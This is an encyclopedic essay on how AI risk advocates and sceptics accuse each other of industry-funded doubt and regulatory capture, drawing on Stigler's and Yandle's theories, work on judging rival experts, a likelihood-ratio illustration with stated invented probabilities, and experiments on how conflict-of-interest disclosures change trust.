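# Accusations of industry-funded doubt and regulatory capture in the AI risk debate

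## The two accusations and who makes them

Some researchers, company heads and campaigners, here called "AI risk advocates", argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and that policy should respond. "AI risk sceptics" doubt the danger, or doubt that it justifies regulation now. Both camps include people with a great deal of money at stake, and members of each accuse the other of arguing in bad faith to serve their financial interests.

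Both camps include people who run AI companies. Among the risk advocates are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, and Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. LeCun, who also runs an AI company, is a sceptic. Other prominent sceptics are Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and David Sacks, an investor who served as President Donald Trump's AI czar. Sceptics in this sense may still accept some worries. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts a May 2025 podcast in which Sacks called loss of control over AI a legitimate thing to worry about but complained that others had hyped it far beyond the evidence.

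### What each camp alleges

Sceptics of AI risk are accused of being doubt merchants, people who spread uncertainty about a hazard on behalf of those who profit from it. The phrase goes back to *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described scientists who disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain and global warming. The argument about AI starts from the fact that many companies and investors earn more the later the rules arrive. They can delay rules without proving that AI is safe if legislators believe that the experts disagree, and paying for disagreement costs much less than complying with a law. The sceptics they fund can be sincere, because money can give people who already hold that view a platform, a lobbying operation and an election fund.

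*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) bluntly accuses the industry in its headline of paying for a policy, which is different from paying for doubt. The article relayed a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now disliked his improvised crackdown more than anything his predecessor had proposed. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) came closer to the charge of paying for doubt, complaining that Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto ignored or belittled evidence of social and economic harm.

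The charge against risk advocates has two strands. One concerns large AI companies. Audits and pre-release tests are fixed costs, which an established company can absorb and a startup often cannot. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that freely downloadable "open" models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a rule that slows everyone outside the leading firms protects a lead they would otherwise lose. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* goes further, arguing that the leading companies lose money because they must keep outspending one another, and that an agreed slowdown would let them spend less without fear that a rival will overtake them. Cartels usually fail because members cheat, but the article argues that outside evaluators inside every company would prevent cheating, much as nineteenth-century railways lobbied for published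 rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others.

Townhall's September 2026 column also argues that big companies prefer audits to product liability, because liability grows with the damage a product does. That argument has since weakened. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the rules Amodei proposed on 30 November would leave companies liable for harm even when they comply.

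The other strand concerns donors and extends to people who have never worked for an AI company. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, were early investors in Anthropic and are major funders of groups that warn about AI. Townhall's column joins the two strands: "The people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated." "Own" overstates the stake of investors who hold part of the company, but some of Anthropic's investors do fund that movement.

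### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

When company heads asked for regulation in September 2026, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an economist had answered that question half a century earlier, arguing that industries often seek regulation, of the kind that protects them.

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation, and that the rules then work mainly for its benefit. The state can tax, forbid and compel, which no company can do, and Stigler listed four things an industry may want from that power: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers want margarine suppressed) and fixed prices. Industries usually prefer barriers to entry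 over cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. His best-known example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also tested the idea on truck weight limits in the American states in the early 1930s. Railways lost most business to trucks on short hauls, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail haul was short, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. The data fitted these predictions, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler inferred influence from the match between rules and interests, and he needed no evidence about what any railway manager thought or said. Accusers of AI companies reason in the same way,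 but many of the rules they object to are still proposals, so they have far fewer enacted rules to compare with the companies' interests.

The phrase "regulatory capture" now stands for the idea that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article does not contain the phrase. In the AI debate, the complaint is that a few companies will use the rules against the rest. Stigler's theory supports this complaint less than the accusers tend to assume, because he held that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. In 1959, for example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent.

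Later economists have also qualified the general claim. According to an assessment on ProMarket, Stigler's most famous line "overclaims". Sam Peltzman's subtler amendment, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises, is that a rule can favour large firms and still improve health or safety. In US drug approval, for example, an established company can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than a small innovator can.

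The second borrowed idea comes from Bruce Yandle, who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission when he published it in 1983. In the 1970s he had reviewed proposed regulations for the government and expected businesses to welcome his efforts to cut costly ones, but some feared he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with the example of Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores for the day. Baptists campaign for such laws out of conviction. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also like them because their legal competitors have to close. Both groups gain, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

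The model does not require the two groups to meet, or the Baptists to be insincere or wrong. Sunday drinking may well do harm. The model explains why certain laws pass and last, but does not show whether a given law is good. Yandle called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

### Andreessen's version

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Three weeks later, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) applied Yandle's terms to the AI debate, using national Prohibition as the example instead of the Sunday laws. Andreessen's Baptists are people who truly believe that AI threatens human existence. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved vendors from startups and open-source software. His precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act of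 2010, the American banking reform that followed the financial crisis. He wrote that reformers wanted to end banks that were "too big to fail", and that the same banks are now much larger.

Andreessen then stretched Yandle's model by suggesting that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too, and he counted universities, think tanks and activist groups among the funders. Yandle's bootlegger profits from what the law does to competitors, but a salaried researcher is paid whether or not any law passes, and might even lose work if a law settled the matter. The salary may still be a reason for suspicion, but it is an ordinary conflict of interest (a stake that could influence a person's judgement, whether or not it does), and Yandle's theory adds nothing to that concern. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in margin notes on Andreessen's essay, followed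 the link behind the word "universities" and found a Stanford project whose researchers had reported many benefits of AI alongside some causes for concern. He said it was a lie to describe them as paid attackers.

The model also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology startups that stand to gain if rules for AI stay light. Yandle had pointed out that regulation relieves some and burdens others, and that removing it does too. A campaign against rules can therefore have its own believers and profiteers. A later a16z essay, *The Precautionary Empire*, repeats the Baptists-and-bootleggers argument about advocacy groups and presents the firm's political programme as a defence of "builders", but does not apply the argument to the firm.

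Andreessen added that identifying the actors and attacking their motives is not enough, and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. His answer was that AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and cannot want to kill anybody. A few paragraphs later he returned to motives, describing AI safety as a profession whose members are "paid to be doomers".

### Critics who distrust both camps

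A third group thinks the debate over extinction suits the industry whichever side wins. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that campaigns for accountability in the use of automated systems, takes this view in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. The paper criticises longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. It argues that longtermists dwell on risks that do not threaten anyone's business model, because profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it does not. Meanwhile, a company can point to its safety research and avoid answering for discrimination, working conditions or the water and energy its data centres use.

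Other critics say that talk of extinction is advertising, because a product that could end the world sounds capable enough to do a company's routine work. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects the hype, distraction and capture theories, mainly because company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies and because experts without company ties are just as worried.

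The three theories are also hard to reconcile. Inviting regulators to inspect its models is a strange way for a company to distract them from its present conduct. AlgorithmWatch's argument is most persuasive about research grants and conference talk, which cost a company little. It is harder to apply to the November 2026 proposals, which InfoCom reports would allow the government to block a model's training or use.

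### From 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, warned that companies with a profit motive could turn doubt about superintelligence into a political tool. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen's essay followed in June, and in October LeCun and Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, accused large companies of stoking fear to hold back open-source rivals. In 2024 the two camps traded these accusations over SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for developers of very large AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety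 concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes and disputes the accusation. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Sacks replied the next day that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission, and that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post. Vice President JD Vance said the request felt to him like "a bit of a trojan horse", in a remark that Rupar (2026) posted on 14 September. On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, and the next day Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objected that the whole scheme would depend on institutions close to his company.

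### Four claims inside one accusation

Someone who calls an opponent a doubt merchant or a tool of regulatory capture usually makes several claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Interest: the speaker, or whoever pays the speaker, stands to gain or lose money or power.
2. Influence: that interest shaped what the speaker said.
3. Falsity: what the speaker said is false or misleading.
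4. Effect: it changed policy.

Most accusations prove only that the accused has an interest. Alexander writes that LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried", and leaves the reader to connect the two. Townhall's sentence about the owners of Anthropic does the same from the other side. Interests are easy to prove because shareholdings, jobs and grants are often on public record.

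Influence is much harder to prove. After years of weighing what companies tell reporters, Albergotti judged that Amodei and his cofounder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". If he is right, nobody bought their opinions. But a funder can shape a debate without changing anyone's mind, by choosing which sincere people to pay, so sincerity does not fully rule out influence.

Whether a speaker is paid does not settle whether a claim is true. Andreessen concedes this when he writes that self-interested "bootleggers" exploit sincere "Baptists" even when the Baptists are right. His banking example also shows how easily lobbying can be credited with an effect that has not been proven. The growth of the largest banks after 2010 shows that they did well under the Dodd-Frank Act, but to show that their lobbying produced the act, one would have to trace particular provisions back to it.

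The two accusations require different claims. A doubt merchant has an interest and misleads people on its behalf, whether or not the campaign stops the law. Regulatory capture requires an interest and an effect, but not a falsehood. AI could be as dangerous as Amodei says, and a law against the danger could still be written to suit Anthropic. Proof that Amodei was worried years before he had a company is therefore a good answer to the charge that he invented the worry to sell a product, but it doesn't answer someone who has read the draft law and found that only three companies could comply with it. Similarly, proof that a sceptic owns AI shares doesn't show whether the sceptic would have said the same without them.

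## When a speaker's interests should change what we believe

Suppose an investor in AI companies writes that a proposed law would ruin startups. If he cites a clause requiring every developer to pay for a yearly audit and compares the price of an audit with a typical startup's budget, readers can check the clause and the arithmetic themselves, so his shareholdings make no difference. If he writes only that he has watched rules like these kill small companies for twenty years, readers have to take his word for it, and his shareholdings matter a good deal.

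The investor makes an argument when he cites the clause and the sum, and that argument should be judged by its premises and logic. His twenty years of experience are offered as testimony, which is a reason to believe something only if the speaker knows the subject and reports it honestly. Evidence about his knowledge or honesty therefore affects how much we should trust his testimony.

People who reject a claim just because of where it came from commit the genetic fallacy. *Arguments X*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives examples from both sides of American politics. One person dismisses a Wall Street Journal report that lower taxes will boost growth, saying the paper always sides with the Republicans. Another dismisses a National Public Radio report that lower taxes will increase inequality, saying the broadcaster has a liberal bias. It is reasonable to notice an outlet's leanings,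 but they don't settle what lower taxes do.

Most public claims mix argument with testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes industrialists whose own studies show that their factories pollute within the legal limits. Critics who dismiss the studies as self-serving may be rejecting sound work. But readers who cannot visit the factory also have to trust that the company put its instruments in the right places and reported every reading, and that part is testimony. They can reasonably keep the study and ask somebody else to repeat the measurements. The same applies when a company reports how its AI model behaved in a safety test that nobody outside the company has run.

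### When a personal attack is fair

Logicians call an attack on the speaker an ad hominem, and textbooks usually treat it as an error. In the "circumstantial" version, as Hitchcock summarises the textbooks in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the attacker alleges that the opponent's position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. Both AI camps often make this accusation against each other. Hitchcock himself denies that there is any such fallacy.

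The philosopher Douglas Walton held that some ad hominem attacks are fair, and he tried to work out how to tell which. His labels differ from the textbooks'. Walton's *Ad Hominem Arguments* separates "bias" from "circumstantial", a word he reserves for the charge that people's conduct contradicts what they say. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) gives the example of a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child answers, "You smoke yourself." The child would be wrong to conclude that the parent's argument is worthless, since smoking damages lungs whatever the parent does, but can fairly question the parent's sincerity. The parent may answer that she has tried to stop and can't because nicotine is addictive, which is one more reason never to start.

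Sacks made this kind of attack when he told the AI companies to prove their sincerity by slowing down on their own. A company can answer, much as the parent does, that stopping alone would only hand its lead to a rival. The strength of that answer depends on how close the rivals are. But because a company can give it, continuing to build AI does not show that the company's worry is fake, and even a company with a fake worry could be right about the danger.

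Walton lists questions to ask about each kind of attack, including whether the evidence supports the accusation, whether the speaker's argument depends on credibility, and whether the accuser concludes only that the speaker deserves less trust or that the speaker's conclusion is false. Accusers in the AI debate tend to have good evidence but skip the other two questions. Andreessen's phrase "paid to be doomers" goes further. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, call this sort of move "situationally disqualifying", because the attacker claims that something in the opponent's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take that view at all. A salary can be a good reason to discount what someone says, but it is a bad reason to disqualify them, because almost everybody who knows much about AI is paid by somebody with an interest in it. Similarly, a lawyer may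 legitimately show in cross-examination that a witness has a motive to lie, but the jury still weighs the testimony.

### Choosing between rival experts

Many of the arguments about AI are too technical for most readers to check, which leaves them deciding whom to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied the position of a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little to judge the subject directly. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

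- the arguments each expert gives, including whether one keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer back
- how many other experts agree with each
- credentials, and what other experts think of the two
- the interests and biases of each
- how often each has been right before

Goldman gives common-sense advice for a novice choosing between two experts. If the novice has excellent evidence that one has a distorting interest, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the other more. An interest can distort testimony without anyone lying. An expert witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly has a reason to give strong testimony, because the next job depends on it. Goldman also cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Only 5 percent of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with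 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations. The gap is large, though some of it may be innocent, since companies may mostly pay to study drugs that already look promising.

The advice helps only if one expert has a stake and the other does not. Goldman admits that both often do. Guerrero asks in *Living with Ignorance* whether the novice's situation is hopeless if every expert may be biased, and suggests that we are often in that situation. It is common in the AI debate. Goldman also worried about biases that run through a whole field. Researchers who compete for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and a novice will have trouble noticing because the colleagues who could point it out have the same incentive. Sceptics can raise this concern about AI safety research, and advocates can raise it about AI research in general.

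Goldman thought that past record might be the best guide of the five. Ordinary people today cannot tell whether an astronomer is right to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year can be checked in the same way. Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check this way. A sceptic's record on extinction will look perfect unless extinction happens, and an advocate who warns of it without giving a date cannot be shown to be wrong.

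Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers criteria that anyone with a high-school education and web access can use to judge scientific testimony. She ranks expertise from laypeople up to the leaders of the relevant field. She also lists four things that cast doubt on a speaker's honesty: a conflict of interest, such as money from someone with a stake in what people believe; past scientific dishonesty; misleading use of evidence, such as cherry-picked data; and a habit of misrepresenting opponents or falsely accusing them of dishonesty. The last counts against careless accusers in both AI camps, because wrongly calling an opponent a shill damages the accuser's own credibility.

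Anderson also asks whether speakers respond to criticism. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A person who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered. This check is useful in the AI debate because it requires no information about money or motives. A campaigner who keeps misdescribing a bill after opponents have quoted its text fails this check.

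Her final criterion is agreement among trustworthy experts, which laypeople can find in literature reviews, surveys and formal statements. She advises them to accept a consensus even if a few experts dissent. On climate change, she could point to a survey in which 97 percent of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. Experts have no comparable agreement about AI catastrophe, and she advises laypeople to suspend judgement when there is no consensus. Legislators can't quite do that, because a bill fails if they don't act on it.

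Anderson did not think most people would apply such criteria fairly. She describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which people read statements on global warming attributed to authors with strong academic credentials. When an author called the risk high, 89 percent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that the author was a trustworthy expert, but only 23 percent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the author called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 percent. People who judge credentials this way probably judge conflicts of interest the same way.

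### How much a stake takes away

Goldman uses a more exact method than trusting the speaker less. He compares the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true with the probability that they would make it if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying your earlier odds for the claim by this ratio gives your new odds.

Suppose you start from even odds that a bill would harm startups, and a law professor with no stake in it says that it would. You think there was a 0.7 chance she would say this if it were true, and a 0.2 chance if it were false, since she might have misread the bill. Dividing 0.7 by 0.2 gives 3.5, so your odds go from 1 to 1 to 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 3.5/4.5, or 78 percent. The table repeats the calculation for an investor who would rather have no AI rules at all, and for a lobbyist whose job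 is to get the bill passed but who admits that it would harm startups. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Who says the bill would harm startups | Chance of saying so if it would | Chance of saying so if it wouldn't | Likelihood ratio | Your belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor with no stake | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Investor who dislikes all AI rules | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 53% |
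| Lobbyist working for the bill | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 91% |

The investor's objection is very weak evidence that the bill would harm startups, because he would probably have objected even if it were harmless. But it isn't evidence against his claim. It raised your belief slightly, and your belief would have stayed at 50 percent if he had been certain to object either way. His objection gives people no reason to conclude that the bill is harmless to startups, only a reason to look elsewhere, for instance at the text of the bill. If he also quotes a clause and works out its cost, his stake doesn't weaken that argument.

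A statement can be evidence for its opposite, but only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. For example, an industry might ignore feeble rules and fight effective ones by calling them useless. If it calls a rule useless with probability 0.9 when the rule would work and 0.3 when it wouldn't, then hearing "useless" should lower your belief that the rule is useless from 50 percent to 25 percent. Accusers who want to reason this way have to show that the speaker keeps quiet about feeble rules, and a list of shareholdings doesn't show that.

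Silence can be informative too. If the investor in the table had read the bill and not objected, your belief that it would harm startups should have dropped to about 33 percent, a much bigger change than his objection produced.

The lobbyist's admission is testimony against interest, meaning a statement that harms the speaker's interests or helps the other side. A lobbyist is unlikely to make such an admission even if it is true, but it is strong evidence because it is ten times less likely if false. The hard part is deciding whether a statement really goes against the speaker's interest. A chief executive who asks the government to regulate his own industry seems to belong in the lobbyist's row, but if the rules would hurt his smaller rivals more than him, he belongs in the investor's row. Much of the argument over Amodei's proposals is about which row he is in, and pointing out that he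 runs an AI company can't settle it, since both readings start from that fact. Statements by people who gave up money to speak are easier to classify.

The number of speakers matters less than it seems to. If ten investors like the one in the table each study the bill separately and all object, multiplying their ten ratios together gives about 3.2, so your belief rises to about 76 percent, roughly where one professor alone would put it. If nine of them signed the tenth one's letter without reading the bill, your belief rises only to 53 percent, the same as with one investor. Goldman proves that a second believer adds nothing if he is just as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true. Open letters can have this problem, and so can groups that share one funder, although sharing a funder does not by itself make people copy each other.

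Someone who trusts investors more might change the 0.8 in the table to 0.4, and the investor's word would then bring you to 69 percent. Most disagreement about whether a speaker's money matters is about this number, the chance that the speaker would have said the same thing if the facts had been different. You can't learn it from the speaker's finances. You need to know what the speaker said before the money arrived, or what similar people without the money say.

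### Doubt for political ends

In his institute's *October Newsletter* (2018), Baum compared the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, with the debate over global warming. He drew on a distinction between intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, and politicised scepticism, which people voice in public to get something else, such as lighter regulation or more secure research funding, though one statement can serve both purposes.

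Baum had three reasons to expect politicised doubt about superintelligence. The companies that might build it would have a strong financial motive to avoid regulation. There was already a lot of sincere scepticism they could use. And because nobody had built the technology, nobody could settle the question by examining a working system, so doubt could last a long time even among honest scholars. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had profited from doubt in a similar way.

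When Baum looked, though, he found only "small hints" of it. There were no advertising campaigns, and most sceptics didn't attack the scholars who were worried. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, but he apologised for it in a postscript. The hints Baum found included academics who seemed keen to protect their field from another funding collapse like those that followed earlier hype, and company heads such as Mark Zuckerberg who played down the danger. In a companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), he again saw "only hints" of such behaviour from AI companies. He expected much more if regulation became a serious prospect. It since has, so his finding is a baseline and tells us little about sceptics today.

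Baum accepted that the sceptics might be right, and that regulation might do more harm than good even if they were wrong. He also noted that a company could instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and escape regulation. His distinction is hard to apply because it depends on intentions, which outsiders can't observe. Anderson's question about whether the speaker answers criticism is easier to apply, but it will miss a polite and well-prepared propagandist.

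In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was blunter, calling the conflict of interest among AI researchers and technology executives "obvious" and saying that any ethics panel would flag it. He argued that because their careers, funding, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development, they will find it very hard to accept that their product might be unsafe and need outside review. He quoted Upton Sinclair's remark about how hard it is to make a man understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. Yampolskiy also described the sceptics as smart and ethical, so he was accusing them of fooling themselves, a lesser charge than lying.

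The conflict of interest is a good reason to give less weight to reassurance from people who sell AI, who are in much the same position as the investor in the table. But Yampolskiy also lists it among the causes of AI risk scepticism, next to ignorance of the literature and exposure to weak versions of the arguments, and he takes it as given that the scepticism is a mistake. Explaining why the sceptics are wrong is useful only once you have shown that they are wrong.

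Sinclair's remark also applies to AI risk advocates. A researcher who studies how AI might kill everyone has a salary, grants and a reputation that depend on other people taking that possibility seriously. Yampolskiy makes the problem worse by classing most AI researchers as the "wrong experts", because someone who builds AI may not understand its dangers. He has a point, since an expert on cement may know little about where to put fire exits. But if builders don't count, the remaining experts are mostly people whose careers depend on the danger being real. He does concede that activists and "thought leaders" may also spread motivated misinformation.

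Discounting everyone with a stake tends to mean discounting many of the people who know the most. Doctors with no connection to the cigarette trade could study what smoking did to lungs, but much of what anyone knows about the most advanced AI systems comes from the companies that build them. The same person can therefore rank high on Anderson's ladder of expertise and also show some of her warning signs about honesty.

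Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey of the sceptics' arguments, were more cautious. They wrote that they could not "in good faith" say whether any sceptic had a hidden agenda, and advised readers to think about motives on both sides, although their introduction had promised to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". In a footnote they answered the charge that safety research is a scheme to collect money. They argued that if all the safety researchers lost their jobs because safety had turned out to be easy, humanity would still be better off than if nobody had looked into it. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the charge, which was about the researchers' own gain, because in this scenario humanity benefits while the researchers lose their jobs.

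## How audiences respond to charges of conflict of interest

Listeners rarely know enough about a speaker to estimate how much more likely the speaker would be to make a claim if it were true than if it were false. In some experiments by psychologists and economists, learning of a financial tie reduced people's confidence in a claim about as much as proof of fraud did.

### Attacks on motives and attacks on evidence

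Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 American college students a list of 24 scientific claims. Half were fillers to hide the purpose of the study. Each of the other twelve came from a named researcher, such as a "Dr. Martinez" who had found that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The team invented the phenomena or chose obscure ones so that students would not have settled opinions about them. Six of these claims stood alone, and the other six each came with one sentence making a different type of criticism. Eight versions of the questionnaire paired claims with criticisms differently.

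The students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), with instructions to judge whether the claim was true, not to judge the researcher. The team then measured how far each criticism moved the rating from the average for the same claim without any criticism, and repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. The table gives the average move towards opposing the claim, in points on the scale, with Cohen's d in brackets. Cohen's d is the move divided by the spread of the answers, and researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect.

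| Criticism of the foot-powder claim | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| He fabricated data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| He fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| His doctorate is from a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
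| Colleagues consider him sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant in either experiment, and neither attack on competence had a reliable effect. A consulting contract hurt the claim about as much as a missing control group or invented data, although Barnes and colleagues had predicted that attacks on the evidence would do the most harm. They suggest that people treat honesty and ability as separate parts of trust, and that doubts about honesty do more damage.

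The wording may explain part of the gap between the results for motives and competence. The questionnaire presented the contract as a fact and the fabrication as an ethics committee's finding, but the sloppiness only as colleagues' opinion. The contract also involved more than a financial tie, because the researcher's findings always favoured whoever was paying him.

These experiments can show that a charge persuades people, but not that it is true or ought to persuade them. Whether Dr. Martinez had a contract depended on the version of the questionnaire, not on whether foot powder prevents cancer, so the team could attribute the change in ratings to the charge. Barnes and colleagues say they did not study what ought to influence people. They note that 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites allege widespread conflicts of interest in medicine, and they suspect that the tactic helps those websites.

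Attacks probably work less well when the subject is familiar. In *Source Related Argumentation Found in Science Websites*, Barnes, Neumann and Draznin-Nagy (2020) compare these results with research on negative political campaigning, which in one analysis had an effect of only 0.04 on the same measure. The AI debate falls somewhere between familiar and unfamiliar subjects, since many people have firm views on Elon Musk but few have firm views on audits of AI models.

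### Who paid, and who could review the paper

A one-sentence charge of conflict of interest leaves out most of the details a careful listener would want. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) varied those details in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,500 people in the US and two groups of academic economists. Participants read a research paper's finding and rated how much they believed it, then read a randomly chosen disclosure about the author and said how it changed their trust. They answered on a seven-point scale from complete distrust to complete trust, which the team converted to percentages, counting "seriously" as 50 percent and "somewhat" as 20.

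Conflicts of interest lowered trust in economics papers by 30 percent on average. Trust fell by 34 percent among the public, 29 percent among ordinary economists and 25 percent among leading economists. The size of the drop varied widely with the kind of conflict.

| What the disclosure revealed | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| $10,000 consulting fee from a firm with a stake | −37% |
| $1 million consulting fee from such a firm | −44% |
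| Author had testified for the government, pay not mentioned | −8% |
| Author had testified for the government for $400,000 | −21% |
| Author had testified for a private company for $400,000 | −36% |
| Data came from the industry, and the result was bad for it | −13% |
| Data came from the industry, and the result was good for it | −27% |
| Company supplied data but waived its right to review the paper | +12% |
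| Company supplied data and could review the paper before release | −52% |

In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, multiplying the fee by a hundred made little difference to trust, which they think suggests that people suspect motivated reasoning more than bribery. Trust fell most when the funder had the right to review a paper before release. A critic who wants to discredit a funded AI researcher would therefore do better to find out whether the funder could hold back the results than how much it paid, and the power to hold back results is also the more relevant fact.

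The private witness lost more trust than the government witness, although Americans do not think especially highly of government. *Public perception of scientists* reports that in 2016 only 13 percent had a great deal of confidence in the executive branch, compared with 18 percent for major companies. People seem to object to the profit motive in particular.

The public was worse than the economists at using some of these details. When a company gave up its right to review, economists' trust rose by about a fifth, but the public's hardly changed. In another case, a paper on taxes and growth came from an author who had earlier written a book arguing that higher taxes help growth. Economists trusted the paper slightly more if it contradicted the book and slightly less if it agreed. The public trusted it 19 percent less either way, even though a finding that goes against the author's published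 view is a kind of testimony against interest.

Economists were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own field. When a paper on supermarket mergers had an author who had testified for a private company for $400,000, specialists in industrial organisation, the field that studies mergers, lowered their trust by 23 percent and financial economists by 39 percent. When a paper on a trading strategy had an author who had received $1 million in consulting fees from a trading firm, financial economists lowered their trust by 15 percent and the merger specialists by 36 percent. Specialists didn't trust papers in their field less to begin with, as they should have if they already expected such ties. Barrios and colleagues conclude that researchers underestimate bias among their close colleagues. The survey can't rule out that specialists also know better which methods are hard to manipulate.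 Under either explanation, AI researchers are likely to be more forgiving than outsiders about the industry's money.

### Studies of doctors and patients

Medical researchers have run similar experiments for longer. According to a summary of earlier experiments in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, disclosing industry funding generally lowers trust in researchers and the perceived quality of their work, and larger payments lower trust further. But patients who learn of such ties are not much less likely to enrol in a trial.

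Not every group reacts to disclosures of industry funding. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, found that study summaries scored an average of 4.64 for credibility when they disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study's result mattered more, with summaries scoring 5.10 when they reported a negative result and 4.29 when they reported a positive one. Psychiatrists may take industry money for granted in drug research, so that they learn nothing new from the disclosure, and may already be wary of positive results.

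People's stated trust may also differ from their behavior. Barrios and colleagues compared citations of papers with and without potential conflicts in two leading economics journals and found no significant difference, although economists in their survey reported substantial distrust. However, Barnes and his co-authors had found in earlier work that ratings like theirs predicted which of two prescription drugs people would choose.

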